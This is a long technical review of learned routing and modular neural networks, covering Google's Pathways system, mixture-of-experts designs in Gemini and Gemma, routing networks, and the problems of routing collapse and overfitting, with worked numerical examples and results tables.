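Barham and colleagues mostly compared Pathways with JAX, a Google programming library that used the older lockstep arrangement. When they ran trivial computations one call at a time, Pathways was slower. The gap closed once each computation ran long enough to hide the delay, which meant at least 2.3 milliseconds per computation on 128 TPUs and 35 milliseconds on 2,048. With computations that long, Pathways kept all 2,048 chips almost fully busy.

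The two systems trained real language models equally fast. The researchers trained four sizes of a model called T5, from 270 million to 11 billion weights, and at each size both systems processed the same number of tokens per second. A model with 3 billion weights trained as quickly on four islands of 32 TPU cores each as on one island of 128.

The largest test used a model with 136 billion weights on two islands of 1,024 cores each. To combine their updates, the islands exchanged about a terabyte of data over the slower network. Training still ran at about 97 per cent of the speed of a single island with 2,048 cores. Google could therefore train very large models on chips in several places without needing one enormous island.

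All these models were dense. The researchers also checked that each model produced identical numerical results on Pathways and JAX, so the experiments compare only speed. A model trained on Pathways should generalise exactly as well as the same model trained on JAX.

Near the end of the paper, Barham and colleagues describe learned routing as something the system should eventually support. They note that almost all models update every weight on every training example, and they want researchers to be able to update different weights for each example, or even for each word or image patch. Their colleagues had told them that existing software made it hard to try new sparse designs with more tasks. The system could already send messages between a changing selection of chips, which routing needs, but Barham and colleagues left a convenient and fast way of writing such models to future work.

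The system saves time by preparing steps in parallel, but learned routing can prevent this. If a router in step A determines whether B or C runs next, and on how many tokens, the hosts may be unable to calculate how much memory to reserve until A has finished. The system must then prepare the steps one after another.

### From PaLM to Gemini

Google's first famous model trained with the Pathways software was PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, which it announced in April 2022. But PaLM was a dense model with no experts or routers, so each token used all 540 billion of its weights.

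Google also used Pathways to train the Gemini models that followed. According to the first Gemini report, JAX and Pathways allowed a single Python process to direct the entire training run. The largest version was trained on chips in several data centres. Training was synchronous, so all the copies of the model combined their updates before starting the next step. The word "asynchronous" in the 2022 paper's title refers to how the system hands out work, not to parts of a model learning at their own pace.

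Later Gemini models use expert subnetworks. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dean described Gemini 1.5 Pro and other Gemini models as mixtures of experts. Both men were then leading Gemini, and Shazeer had led the work on the 2017 layer. The Gemini 2.5 models are also sparse mixtures of experts.

Google doesn't always separate the proposal from the software. Its 2025 *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "JAX and ML Pathways" as the software used in training and links to the 2021 blog post. That post describes a network that learns to route millions of tasks, so it is a poor guide to what the software did for that model.

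Much of what Dean promised in 2021 arrived with Gemini, a single model that does many tasks and takes in text, images, sound and video. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview from no later than February 2026, Dean said Gemini began with a one-page internal memo in which he called it stupid for Google to split its people and chips between competing projects. He wanted one team to train a single model that handled several types of input from the start.

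Routing doesn't account for all of this, though. Training one large network on a lot of varied data turned out to be a good way to get a model that does many things, with or without experts. By 2022, as Barham and colleagues noted, researchers were already settling on large "foundation models" that they could adapt to many tasks. PaLM was a dense model of this kind.

### Why the experts are all alike

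Dean told Patel how Gemini's design differed from his own idea. Its experts were all the same size, and he said its paths "merge back together very fast". He wanted long separate branches, so that material about mathematics could stay separate for longer from material about pictures of cats. He said that Google trained Gemini on the Pathways system but was "not making use of some of its capabilities yet". Those capabilities would allow what he called a "twisty, weird model", with pieces that update at different times.

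A practical explanation for the uniform experts came up later in the same conversation. Chips work efficiently only when they apply the same weights to many tokens at once, because fetching weights from memory is slow compared with multiplying by them. A data centre therefore gathers requests from many users into one large batch.

Suppose a batch contains 4,096 tokens, and a layer sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts. That makes 32,768 assignments, or an average of 256 tokens per expert. If all the experts are the same size and the router spreads the tokens evenly, they all finish together. But suppose each expert has its own chip and one expert needs 100 times as much arithmetic as the others. The other 127 chips will spend 99 per cent of the time waiting.

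Shazeer used the same reasoning to explain that a sparse model's saving comes from sending only a small part of the batch through each expert. People often assume that it comes from less memory traffic, because the model can ignore the weights of unused experts. But with a large batch, almost every expert will receive at least one token, so the chips have to hold and read nearly all the weights.

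Dean wanted future experts to differ by factors of 100 or 1,000 in how much computation they use, with some paths running through many layers and others skipping ahead. He thought this was more practical when a model is answering questions than during training, since requests can move through the model at different speeds. He also suggested keeping extra copies of heavily used experts, such as one for mathematics, and moving a rarely used one, such as an expert on Tahitian dance, into slower memory until a request needs it. Pathways was meant to manage this kind of uneven work.

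The 2019 design conflicts with the most efficient way to use current hardware. Components of different shapes might specialise better, but experts of the same shape keep the chips busy, and Dean offered no measurements showing that better specialisation would outweigh the lost efficiency.

### Modules from a hundred teams

Dean liked the idea of a less regular model mainly because people could work on its parts separately. A company that trains one big model has to fix the mixture of training data in advance. Including more text in minority languages means including less computer code, so the model gets better at those languages and worse at code. Dean imagined that a small group who care about Southeast Asian languages could prepare excellent data, train a module on it and attach the module to the main model. Another group could do the same for Haskell, a programming language. A hundred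 teams at Google could improve the model at once without starting again each time.

He also described how such a model might grow, which the 2019 sketch had left open. Each module would have a large and a small version. The small one would learn to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. The system would then delete the large version, add capacity to the small one, and train it on what it had not yet learned. Repeating this cycle in a thousand modules would let the model expand wherever it needed more skill. A router could also choose between versions, sending an easy sum to the small mathematics module and a hard problem to the large one. The amount of computation would then vary, as Dean had wanted in 2019.

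Shazeer liked the idea of combining models, but he objected that it would make new research ideas harder to test. If Google tested a new kind of router by adding it to a model that teams had been patching for two years, any improvement could come from the router or from some accident of the model's history. Training two models from scratch on the same data, with only the router changed, gives a clean comparison. He thought this was worth the expense while the field was still moving quickly.

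In response, Dean proposed keeping numbered versions of each module. Researchers would freeze the whole model, swap in a new version of the Haskell module, and compare the result with the frozen original. Shazeer agreed that this could make research cheaper and faster, because researchers could test one improvement without retraining the whole model.

I find Dean's answer convincing for improvements to a single module, but less so for changes to the overall design. A new kind of router affects every module at once, and modules trained with the old router may do badly with the new one even if it is better. Shazeer's comparison from scratch still seems necessary for evaluating such changes.

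Modules trained separately may also fail to work together, a technical risk that the two men did not discuss in this exchange. In the work by Schug and colleagues, groups of modules that never appeared in the same training task could arrange their internal units differently and fail when combined. A Haskell module and a Thai module, built by different teams, might each work well with the main model and still fail on a question in Thai about Haskell. Experiments on language models with separately trained modules have since tested how serious this problem is.

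Several of the benefits that Dean and Shazeer listed have little to do with generalisation. A company could train a module on its internal documents and let only its own staff use it. Google could train a module on YouTube data and use it only inside YouTube. Shazeer liked the idea of a module trained on all his private data. These are good reasons to want modules, even if modules never help a model with an unfamiliar task.

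When Patel asked what stood in the way, Dean replied that this would be a very different way of working from how Google currently develops Gemini. He said Google would explore it but needed evidence that it was the right approach. The benefit might be better quality, or something harder to measure, such as letting many teams work in parallel.

### Later statements and models

About a year later, Dean still only hoped for modules, telling Latent Space that it would "be nice" to have ones for 200 languages, robotics and healthcare that engineers could combine and call on when needed. A question about health would activate the health module alongside the main model. He thought looking up documents could supply some of this specialised knowledge, but some should come from training on perhaps a hundred billion or a trillion tokens of health data.

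In the same interview he predicted that general models "will win out over specialized ones in most cases". His example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google first entered with separate systems for formal proofs and for geometry. A year later it used a single model close to the one it offered the public. His prediction is consistent with the Pathways proposal, which was always for one general model with specialised parts inside it. But the example weakens the case for building those parts deliberately, since a general model matched the specialists without a geometry module.

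Another case he gives concerns learning from few examples. Kalamang is a language with about 120 speakers and almost no written text. Google's researchers put all the available material about it into the model's prompt, and the model could then work with the language without any new modules or changes to its weights. In 2019 Dean had hoped that a network would learn new tasks quickly by finding the right components, but this model learned one from material in its prompt. The experts inside the model may have helped, but there is no way to tell without a comparison with a dense model.

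Google has released new models since Dean's two interviews. The most capable of them became generally available on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), and a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis followed on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Dean's remarks about equal experts and fast-merging paths therefore can't settle how Gemini 4 is built.

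The design is known for Gemma 4, a family of smaller models whose weights Google publishes. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both dense models and mixtures of experts, with between 2.3 billion and 31 billion weights. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the mixture-of-experts model has 25.2 billion weights and uses about 3.8 billion on each token. Each expert layer selects 8 of 128 experts, adds one shared expert, and combines their outputs before passing them on, so the paths still merge at every expert layer.

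Raschka also compares its scores with those of the largest dense model in the family.

| Test | Sparse model, 3.8 billion weights active | Dense model, 31 billion weights active |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming problems | 77.1 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 82.3 | 84.3 |

The sparse model uses about an eighth as many weights per token as the dense model and scores only two or three points lower on the three tests. The dense model is somewhat larger overall, which may explain part of its lead. None of the tests measures how quickly a model learns a new kind of task.

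## Routing networks: learning the modules and the router together

Dean's sketch didn't explain how to train a network's routers at the same time as the components they choose between. Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and IBM, had already tried this on a small scale in *Routing Networks* (2017). They built networks in which a router assembles a path from modules one step at a time, and trained the router and modules together from random starting weights. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they and later experiments revealed many of the ways learned routing can fail.

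### How the network builds a path

Suppose a network has several tasks, one of which is to tell five kinds of tree apart, and it receives a photograph of a maple.

1. Ordinary layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers, called the current activation.
2. The router receives the activation, the task label "trees" and the number of steps so far. Some versions use only part of this information.
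3. The router picks a module and the network applies it. The result becomes the new activation.
4. The router picks again. It can choose another module, or pass and leave the activation unchanged.
5. The path ends after a fixed number of steps or when the router chooses to stop. The last activation gives the answer, which should be "maple".

Some versions let a path use the same module several times, like a loop in a program. Others give each step its own set of modules, so the network resembles a stack of layers with a choice of modules at each layer.

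### Training by reward or by approximate gradient

Gradient descent trains the modules on the chosen path. The router needs another method because its choice of module is discrete and can't be differentiated. Rosenbaum and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

One standard method, REINFORCE, picks modules at random according to the router's probabilities and makes rewarded choices more likely. If r is the reward and p_j is the probability of module j, the chosen module's score changes in proportion to r(1 − p_j), and every other module's score in proportion to −r p_j. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer through module 2 then changes the three scores by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, times the learning rate, and a wrong answer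 reverses the signs. These updates are right on average, but each depends on one random choice, so they are very noisy.

Q-learning instead estimates the reward each module will bring at each step. The router picks the module with the highest estimate, except for a fraction of choices, which it makes at random.

Gumbel-softmax trains the router without rewards. It adds random noise to the router's scores, divides the noisy scores by a number called the temperature, and applies softmax, as *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023) explains. If two modules have noisy scores of 2.3 and 1.9, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. The low temperature comes close to selecting one module, but the weights still change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can train the router and the modules on the same error. A common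 variant selects a single module for the output and uses the smooth weights only to calculate the gradient.

That gradient is slightly wrong because it is calculated for a blend of modules, while the network uses only one. In their 2019 follow-up, Rosenbaum and colleagues measured the effect on small random problems where they could calculate the exact gradient. Gumbel-softmax gave much steadier estimates than REINFORCE, but its average error was larger.

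The reward can also encourage tasks to share modules or to spread out. In the 2019 version, each choice of a module a adds

R(a) = (α / t) × C(a),

where t is the number of steps in the path and C(a) is the share of recent choices that went to module a. If α is 0.3, the path has three steps and the module received 40 per cent of recent choices, the extra reward is 0.04. A positive α favours popular modules and so encourages sharing, while a negative α encourages diversity. A similar term for sharing made little difference in 2017, and the best settings were zero or small.

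### The multi-task results of 2017

Rosenbaum and colleagues tested the design on three collections of image tasks. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of 100 classes in 20 groups, and each group became a task with five possible answers and 2,500 training images. The researchers made ten more tasks from mini-ImageNet, another set of photographs, each with five randomly grouped classes. Each of the ten MNIST tasks was to decide whether a handwritten digit was a particular number.

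The most successful router had a separate agent for every task. Each agent stored the probability of choosing each module at each step, and did not use the image to decide. Routing applied to the network's last three layers, each with as many modules as there were tasks. The table shows accuracy on new images at the end of training.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
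| Routing, one agent per task | 60% | 57% | 99% |
| Cross-stitch network, which blends all modules | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| All layers shared except the last | 49% | 51% | 95% |
| Separate copies of the last three layers for each task | 42% | 48% | 96% |

The network with separate copies had as many modules as the routing network, and both ran one module per layer on each image. The routing network's 18-point lead on CIFAR-100 therefore probably came from sharing modules between suitable tasks. Its lead was smaller on mini-ImageNet, where the randomly grouped tasks had less in common. On MNIST, a network that always outputs "no" scores 90 per cent, so the cross-stitch network learned nothing useful.

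Routing also saved computation. Training on CIFAR-100 took 5.6 hours, compared with about 38 for the cross-stitch network, which uses soft routing.

These accuracy gains are on new examples of known tasks. The agents generally settled on one module per step, so each task ended up with a fixed path, and a new task would have no path. The researchers tried adding an agent for each new task and training it on a few examples while the modules changed very slowly, but reported only that the results were "mixed".

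A single agent that received both the activation and the task label reached about 44 per cent on CIFAR-100. In the cases the researchers examined, it often used just one or two modules at each step and sent every task through them.

### The unstable start

At the start of training, the router has no basis for choosing between modules, because none of them is good yet. The modules can't specialise either, because the router sends them an arbitrary mixture of inputs. In 2019 Rosenbaum and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem and showed that some networks never overcome it.

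With the task labels removed, a single router chose every step from the activation alone. It did no better than chance on CIFAR-100. On a language task about what one sentence implies about another, it scored zero because it settled on a fourth answer that existed only because of how the program was written, while the task has three.

A change at one step alters the inputs to all later steps. If the router replaces module 2 with module 3 early in a path, it has to make its later choices from lists of numbers it has never received before.

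Giving each step its own router made the problem easier. Routers trained with Q-learning then began to learn and still used a variety of modules. So did routers trained with advantage learning, a related method that compares each module's estimated reward with the average. But accuracy stayed about 30 per cent below that of routers with task labels, and even below that of an ordinary network without routing.

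Rosenbaum and colleagues also found that lowering the router's learning rate helped steady early training, and that plain gradient descent worked best for the network as a whole. More elaborate versions carry over momentum from earlier updates, but in a routing network those updates may come from different paths, so the accumulated direction can be wrong for the current one. Neither measure is a general solution. Current mixture-of-experts language models largely avoid this instability through top-k selection and load balancing.

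### Starting with short problems

A curriculum, which presents easy problems before hard ones, is another remedy for the unstable start. *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (Chang, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used one to train a router that could solve longer problems than any in its training data.

The main test was arithmetic in five languages. The network received an expression in one language and had to give the last digit of the answer in another. Its modules were either reducers, which turn three neighbouring symbols such as "3 + 4" into one, or translators, which change the language of the whole expression. Only the router was given the target language, so a module could not learn to do an entire task by itself. The router received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.01 for each step.

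Training started with expressions of two numbers and gradually added longer ones, up to five numbers. It covered 20 of the 25 ordered pairs of languages (the 25 include each language paired with itself). The test used the other five pairs and expressions of ten numbers.

One test expression was 0 − 6 + 1 + 7 × 3 × 6 − 3 + 7 − 7 × 7, written in Pig Latin, with the answer required in Spanish. The network had never trained on that pair of languages, but it had trained on going from Pig Latin to numerals and from numerals to Spanish, and the router combined the two. The network reduced the expression step by step to the numeral 6, then applied a translator to get "seis".

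This is systematic generalisation with a learned router. An ordinary recurrent network, which reads the symbols in order, failed on the ten-number expressions even with ten times as much data. The routing network still got about 60 per cent right on expressions of 100 numbers, where guessing would give 10 per cent. It did worse without the curriculum, and even with the curriculum it generalised well only about a million training iterations after the last data were added.

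In a simpler version with only numerals, the ordinary network did generalise when it had ten times the data. Routing's advantage there was that it needed fewer examples.

The choice of modules also affected how well the network generalized. With four reducers and no translators, it fitted its training data but failed on new language pairs. Each source language appeared with only four target languages in training, so each reducer could learn to produce one of those four. When the researchers added five translators, some runs solved the test perfectly, although the network could have fitted the training data without using a translator.

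Chang and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits that they shifted, rotated or resized. The router had to undo the changes so that a fixed classifier could recognize the digit. Two ordinary networks did better than the routing network on combinations of two changes that had appeared in training, and one of them also did better on new combinations of two. On combinations of three changes, none of which appeared in training, both ordinary networks were less than a third as accurate as the routing network. For this test, the researchers built modules suited to rotating, resizing and shifting, and gave the network the number of steps to take.

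People therefore supplied much of the structure in both experiments. Chang and colleagues say that finding the subproblems without a curriculum or such restrictions on the modules remains a major challenge, and that the training is tricky to tune. A curriculum is also impossible when nobody can order the data by difficulty. But newer work still supports using one. In 2026, Kong and colleagues withheld a routing step from a language model's training and then added it back, and short chains containing that step helped more than long ones.

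### How one module takes over

Collapse can happen even when the right solution is available. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with data that follow two straight lines. Suppose half the data follow y = 2x and the rest follow y = −x, and each of three modules multiplies x by one learned slope. The table gives each module's squared errors at x = 1 before training.

| Module | Starting slope | Error on y = 2x | Error on y = −x |
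|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 36 |
| C | −4 | 36 | 9 |

Module A has the smallest error on both lines, so the router sends it every input. Training then moves its slope to 0.5, halfway between 2 and −1, and its error becomes 2.25 on each line. Module B could fit y = 2x with a slope of 2, but its error on that line won't be smaller than module A's until its slope falls below 3.5, and its slope changes only when the router selects it. Each early selection gives a large error, which makes the router less likely to select it again. The network ends up fitting a single line between the two, although modules B and C could have fitted both exactly.

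A neglected module also recovers slowly for a mathematical reason. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse how a softmax router's probabilities change during training. With two experts, the probability p of the neglected one grows at the rate

2p²(1 − p)² × D,

where D is the advantage of using that expert. If D stays the same, p rises about 80 times more slowly at 1 per cent than at 10 per cent. With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster, depending on how the other experts' probabilities relate to their usefulness.

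One experiment used a small language model with eight experts per layer and pushed selected experts down to average routing probabilities of between 0.5 and 4 per cent. These experts took an average of 796 training steps to return to 5 per cent, counting those that had not recovered by the end of the run as taking the full 1,024. Removing part of the training signal that distinguished the neglected expert from its main rival added 44 steps. How quickly an expert recovers therefore depends partly on how clearly the gradient favours it.

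### Remedies for collapse

The 2019 paper by Rosenbaum and colleagues lists three remedies for collapse: rewarding diversity, routing by task labels and separating the router's training from that of the modules. The evidence for rewarding diversity was weak. The reward had no visible effect on CIFAR-100, and on the language task it sped up learning without making the router's choices more varied. Task labels helped much more. When the researchers replaced the labels with an extra router that assigned each image to one of several further routers, nearly every training method collapsed within ten passes through the data, and accuracy only matched that of an ordinary network.

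In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) developed the method that separates the two kinds of training. It stores a path for each training example, initially chosen at random, and then alternates between two stages.

1. The router proposes new paths for some examples, ten each in the language experiment. For each example, the system keeps whichever path a, old or new, has the highest value of p(y | x, a) × p(a | x). This is the probability that the path gives the right answer y, times the probability that the router would choose it.
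2. The stored paths stay fixed for several gradient steps, 15 in the language experiment. These steps train the modules on the examples assigned to them and train the router to predict the stored paths.

A module that starts slightly behind has time to improve on its own examples before the next comparison. Kirsch and colleagues found that this prevented collapse without any reward for diversity, as long as the second stage ran for enough steps.

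They tested the method on predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, which has about 0.9 million words of text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct words higher probability. Choosing one of 15 modules at each word gave a perplexity of 229.7, compared with 240.8 for the same design trained by REINFORCE and 247.4 for a network with one fixed module. A network with three fixed modules scored 241.3 and used about three times the computation. Some modules specialised in recognisable contexts, such as numbers or the beginnings of sentences.

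But each module had only eight units, and choosing three modules out of 15 gave a worse score of 246.5. Noisy top-k selection did worst, at 422.6, though large language models later adopted a similar method. Results from networks this small are a poor guide to which method works at scale.

More recently, *Spectral Manifold Regularization for Stable and Modular Routing in Deep MoE Architectures* (Delibasoglu, 2026) made collapse easier to prevent by adding penalties based on the singular values of the router's weights, which measure how strongly the weights respond to different directions in the input. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. If the values are 3, 0.1 and 0.1, the stable rank is about 1, and the router's scores depend almost entirely on one direction. If they are 1, 1 and 1, it is 3. One penalty keeps the stable rank near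 a chosen target so that the router uses several features of the input. Another keeps the largest singular value near a target, which limits how sharply the scores can change between similar inputs.

Delibasoglu combined these penalties with load balancing and with a router that picks experts by their distance from learned reference points. The test networks classified photographs of cars, cats, elephants and faces, with about 1,600 images per class. Each network then trained briefly on one new photograph mixed with a few old ones. The table shows accuracy before this update and the average change afterwards, in percentage points.

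| Router | Accuracy, 2 layers of 2 experts | Change | Accuracy, 4 layers of 4 experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | −1.41 | 71.6% | −4.72 |
| Distance-based | 83.3% | +0.47 | 76.8% | −1.22 |
| Distance-based with spectral penalties | 83.0% | +0.41 | 80.4% | −0.32 |

The ordinary router sent every image down one path, so the update changed weights that all four classes used. In the smaller network, distance-based routing prevented this without the spectral penalties, which helped only in the deeper network. Because the new photographs came from the same four classes, the experiment is evidence about forgetting but doesn't test whether the router could handle a new task.

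Another recent method does without a learned router. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer into groups of units and keep only the group that responds most strongly to each image. They add a penalty based on entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one module and highest when it is spread evenly:

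penalty = average entropy for single images − entropy of the average over all images.

With four modules, the maximum entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. The penalty is 0 − 0 = 0 if every image uses the same module, and 1.39 − 1.39 = 0 if the router spreads its probability evenly for every image. It reaches its lowest value, −1.39, when the router makes a confident choice for each image and uses the modules equally overall, so it discourages both collapse onto one module and indecision.

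*How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that under one standard rule for enlarging networks, the training signal to a soft router fades as the network gets wider, until the router gives every expert the same weight.

Rossigneux and Haroun's network was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Images from related classes, such as different dog breeds, went to the same module about three times as often as they would by chance. The modules specialised without labels for these groups, but the network did not become more accurate.

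Preventing collapse often does not improve accuracy. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition system in which a change to the router raised the effective number of experts per example from 1.88 to 3.25 without significantly improving accuracy. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that even when the router uses all modules evenly, several may have learned the same thing, which is also a form of collapse.

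### Enough paths to fit the noise

A router that uses its modules freely can overfit. Suppose three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and a route can have one to three steps. There are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 routes. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, they produce 19 distinct slopes, from 0.001 to 27.

Rosenbaum and colleagues use these three slopes to show how a router can fit random errors in the data. For example, suppose the true relationship is y = 0.8x and the measurements are noisy.

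| x | Measured y | True line | Route that fits best | Slope of route | Routed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 3 × 3 × 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 1.81 | 1.60 | 3 × 3 × 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.80 |

The single module with slope 0.8 has a total squared error of about 0.13 on these measurements. The routed network's error is about 0.0003, but the network has fit the noise. A new measurement at x = 1.5 will probably be near 1.20, but the network will predict 0.96.

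The router causes the overfitting here by choosing a different route for each point, though none of the modules is overfitted. Deeper networks can be worse because they have many more routes. In real networks the order of the modules usually matters too, so fewer routes give the same result.

Kirsch and colleagues ran into this problem on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Routing raised accuracy on the training images but not on new ones, because the router relied on specific features of the training images. A more restricted router reduced the overfitting considerably. In one of the 2019 language experiments, a routed network and an ordinary one both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the routed one was about 10 per cent less accurate on new examples.

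Routing by task label prevents this kind of overfitting, because a label doesn't identify individual examples. Rosenbaum and colleagues also tried training the router and the modules on separate parts of the data, but this lowered accuracy. Delibasoglu's limit on how sharply router scores can change might help, because it makes neighbouring inputs harder to route differently. The 2026 experiments measured forgetting, so they don't show whether it does.

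### Too little flexibility or too much

Collapse and overfitting are opposite errors in how finely the router divides the data. Suppose there are N noisy measurements at x = 1, half from the line y = 2x and half from y = −x, and other information in the input shows which line each belongs to. The router divides the measurements into G equal groups, and the network predicts the average of each group. Its expected squared error, measured against the true lines, is

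error = B(G) + σ²G / N.

B(G) is the error from putting different lines in the same group, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other term grows with G because smaller groups give less reliable averages. On the training data, the expected error is B(G) + σ²(1 − G / N), which falls as G grows. With 100 measurements and a noise variance of 1, and with no group mixing the two lines once there is more than one group, the errors are:

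| Groups | Error against the true lines | Error on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

Two groups are best, but training error keeps falling as the number of groups grows, until every measurement has its own. Training the router only to reduce that error can therefore produce too many groups. Early in training, the router can instead get stuck with one group because it keeps sending every measurement to the module that started out best.

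Rosenbaum and colleagues call the trade-off between collapse and overfitting the flexibility dilemma. A reward for diversity may prevent collapse but make overfitting worse, while a reward for sharing may reduce overfitting but make collapse more likely. Task labels avoid the dilemma by fixing the groups in advance, but they don't help with new tasks.

More data makes the dilemma less severe. With a million measurements, even 100 groups would add only 0.0001 to the error. This helps explain why learned routing has worked better for language models, which train on enormous amounts of text, than for models trained on small collections of images. But the dilemma is severe again for a new task with ten examples if the router has to learn a new division from those examples alone.

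### Modules that learn at different speeds

Routing becomes harder when the modules have different structures. A small module might reach 70 per cent accuracy after 100 updates and stop improving, while a larger one is only at 60 per cent by then but would reach 90 per cent after 1,000. A router that compares them after 100 updates will choose the small one, and the larger one may never get the training it needs. Trying the larger module more often can also cause problems, because each unsuitable example can disrupt what it has already learned.

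Rosenbaum and colleagues tried to reduce that problem by shrinking the updates to modules whenever a path included an exploratory choice, but this had very little effect. Advantage learning seemed more promising. Ordinary Q-learning can underrate a module that has improved through training on other inputs, because the router's estimate for the current input is out of date. Advantage learning partly corrects for this by comparing estimates with the average, and it was one of only two methods that did not collapse completely in the test with the extra router.

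Architecture search can avoid the problem by training every candidate to completion before comparing them, but this takes a lot of compute and happens outside the routing network. Ramachandran and Le had some success in 2019 with modules of different structures, though these learned at similar speeds. Current language models mostly avoid the problem by giving their routed experts the same shape. It would matter again for the varied components in Dean's sketch.

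### Missing theory

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the available actions stay the same. In a routing network, choosing module 2 can lead to a wrong answer early in training and a correct one later, because module 2 has changed. The usual guarantees that a method will find a good policy therefore don't apply.

In the 2017 work, the agents were players in a game where each one's choices affect the others, while Chang and colleagues treated each module as a step of computation that the router decides whether to run. According to Rosenbaum and colleagues, neither description fully accounts for how training the router and training the modules interfere with each other. Gumbel-softmax has a cleaner justification, since a single gradient method trains both the router and the modules, but in their experiments it did no better than comparable reinforcement learning methods and usually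 did worse than Q-learning.

Xu and colleagues have since filled part of this gap with equations for a router and experts that learn together. In their simplified model, routing can concentrate on a few experts for a long time if the experts learn slowly. But as long as the experts keep learning at some fixed rate, every expert ends up with a probability above zero, so collapse in this model is temporary. However, all the experts learn to produce a single target together, which leaves no work to divide between them, so the theorem doesn't show when a router will find a good division.

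## A controlled test of whether routers find the right division of work

Nobody knows the best way to divide work between modules on real data, so nobody can measure how far a router falls short of it. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) avoids this problem by generating data from known rules. The ideal routing gives each rule its own module, and the researchers could compare learned routers with it. They trained about 20,000 networks.

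### Data made from known rules

Every example consists of some numbers and a label that names the rule for combining them. If the numbers are 1 and 2, the answer is 3 when the label means "add" and 2 when it means "multiply". In the simplest experiments, rule c computes

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are random numbers and each rule has its own α and β. If one rule has coefficients of 2 and −1 and another has 0.5 and 1, the input (3, 1) gives 5 under one and 2.5 under the other. Some networks had to output y itself (regression), and others only its sign (classification).

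Two other kinds of task use sequences of ten positions, each with a random rule. In the attention tasks, named after the mechanism language models use to look up earlier tokens, the rule determines which two other positions to look up and how to combine their numbers. In the recurrent tasks, the rule determines how to update a running state, so each answer depends on all the rules up to that point.

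The recurrent tasks therefore test new combinations to some extent. With 32 rules there are about 10^15 possible orders of ten rules, and training used only 128 million sequences, so nearly every test sequence had an order the network had not seen. But there are only 1,024 ordered pairs of rules, and training covered each many times.

### Four ways to divide the work

The researchers used 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 rules and always gave the modular networks as many modules as rules. They compared four designs with roughly equal numbers of weights.

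| Network | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Single network | It has no modules |
| Learned router | The weight on each module depends on the numbers and the rule label |
| Rule-only router | The weight on each module depends only on the rule label |
| Correct routing | The researchers assign each rule to its own module |

All four networks receive the rule label, so none has to guess the rule. Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, each design in the table can compute everything that the designs below it can. So if a learned router does worse than correct routing, training failed to find a better solution that the network could represent.

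The rule-only router's task is especially easy, because it can match correct routing just by learning to pair each label with a different module.

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Let R be the number of rules, all equally common, and let p(m) be the average weight that module m receives. Two measures describe collapse:

Collapse-Avg = R / (R − 1) × Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

Collapse-Worst = 1 − R × min p(m)

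Collapse-Avg adds up how far the underused modules fall below an equal share, and Collapse-Worst considers only the least used module.

Specialisation needs separate measures. Alignment is the distance between a table of the average weight each rule puts on each module and the nearest table in which every rule has its own module. Inverse mutual information is 1 − I / log R, where I is how much information the choice of module gives about the rule. Lower is better on every measure.

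The paper illustrates collapse with a four-module network in which one module is idle and another handles two rules. In a simplified version, the average weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. Collapse-Avg is 4/3 × 0.25, or 0.33, and Collapse-Worst is 1. Moving one of the four rules to the idle module would give perfect routing, so alignment is 0.25 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Identifying one of four rules takes 2 bits, and the choice of module supplies 1.5 of them, so inverse mutual information is also 0.25.

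| Routing of four rules | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Alignment | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, another with two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every rule spread evenly over all modules | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
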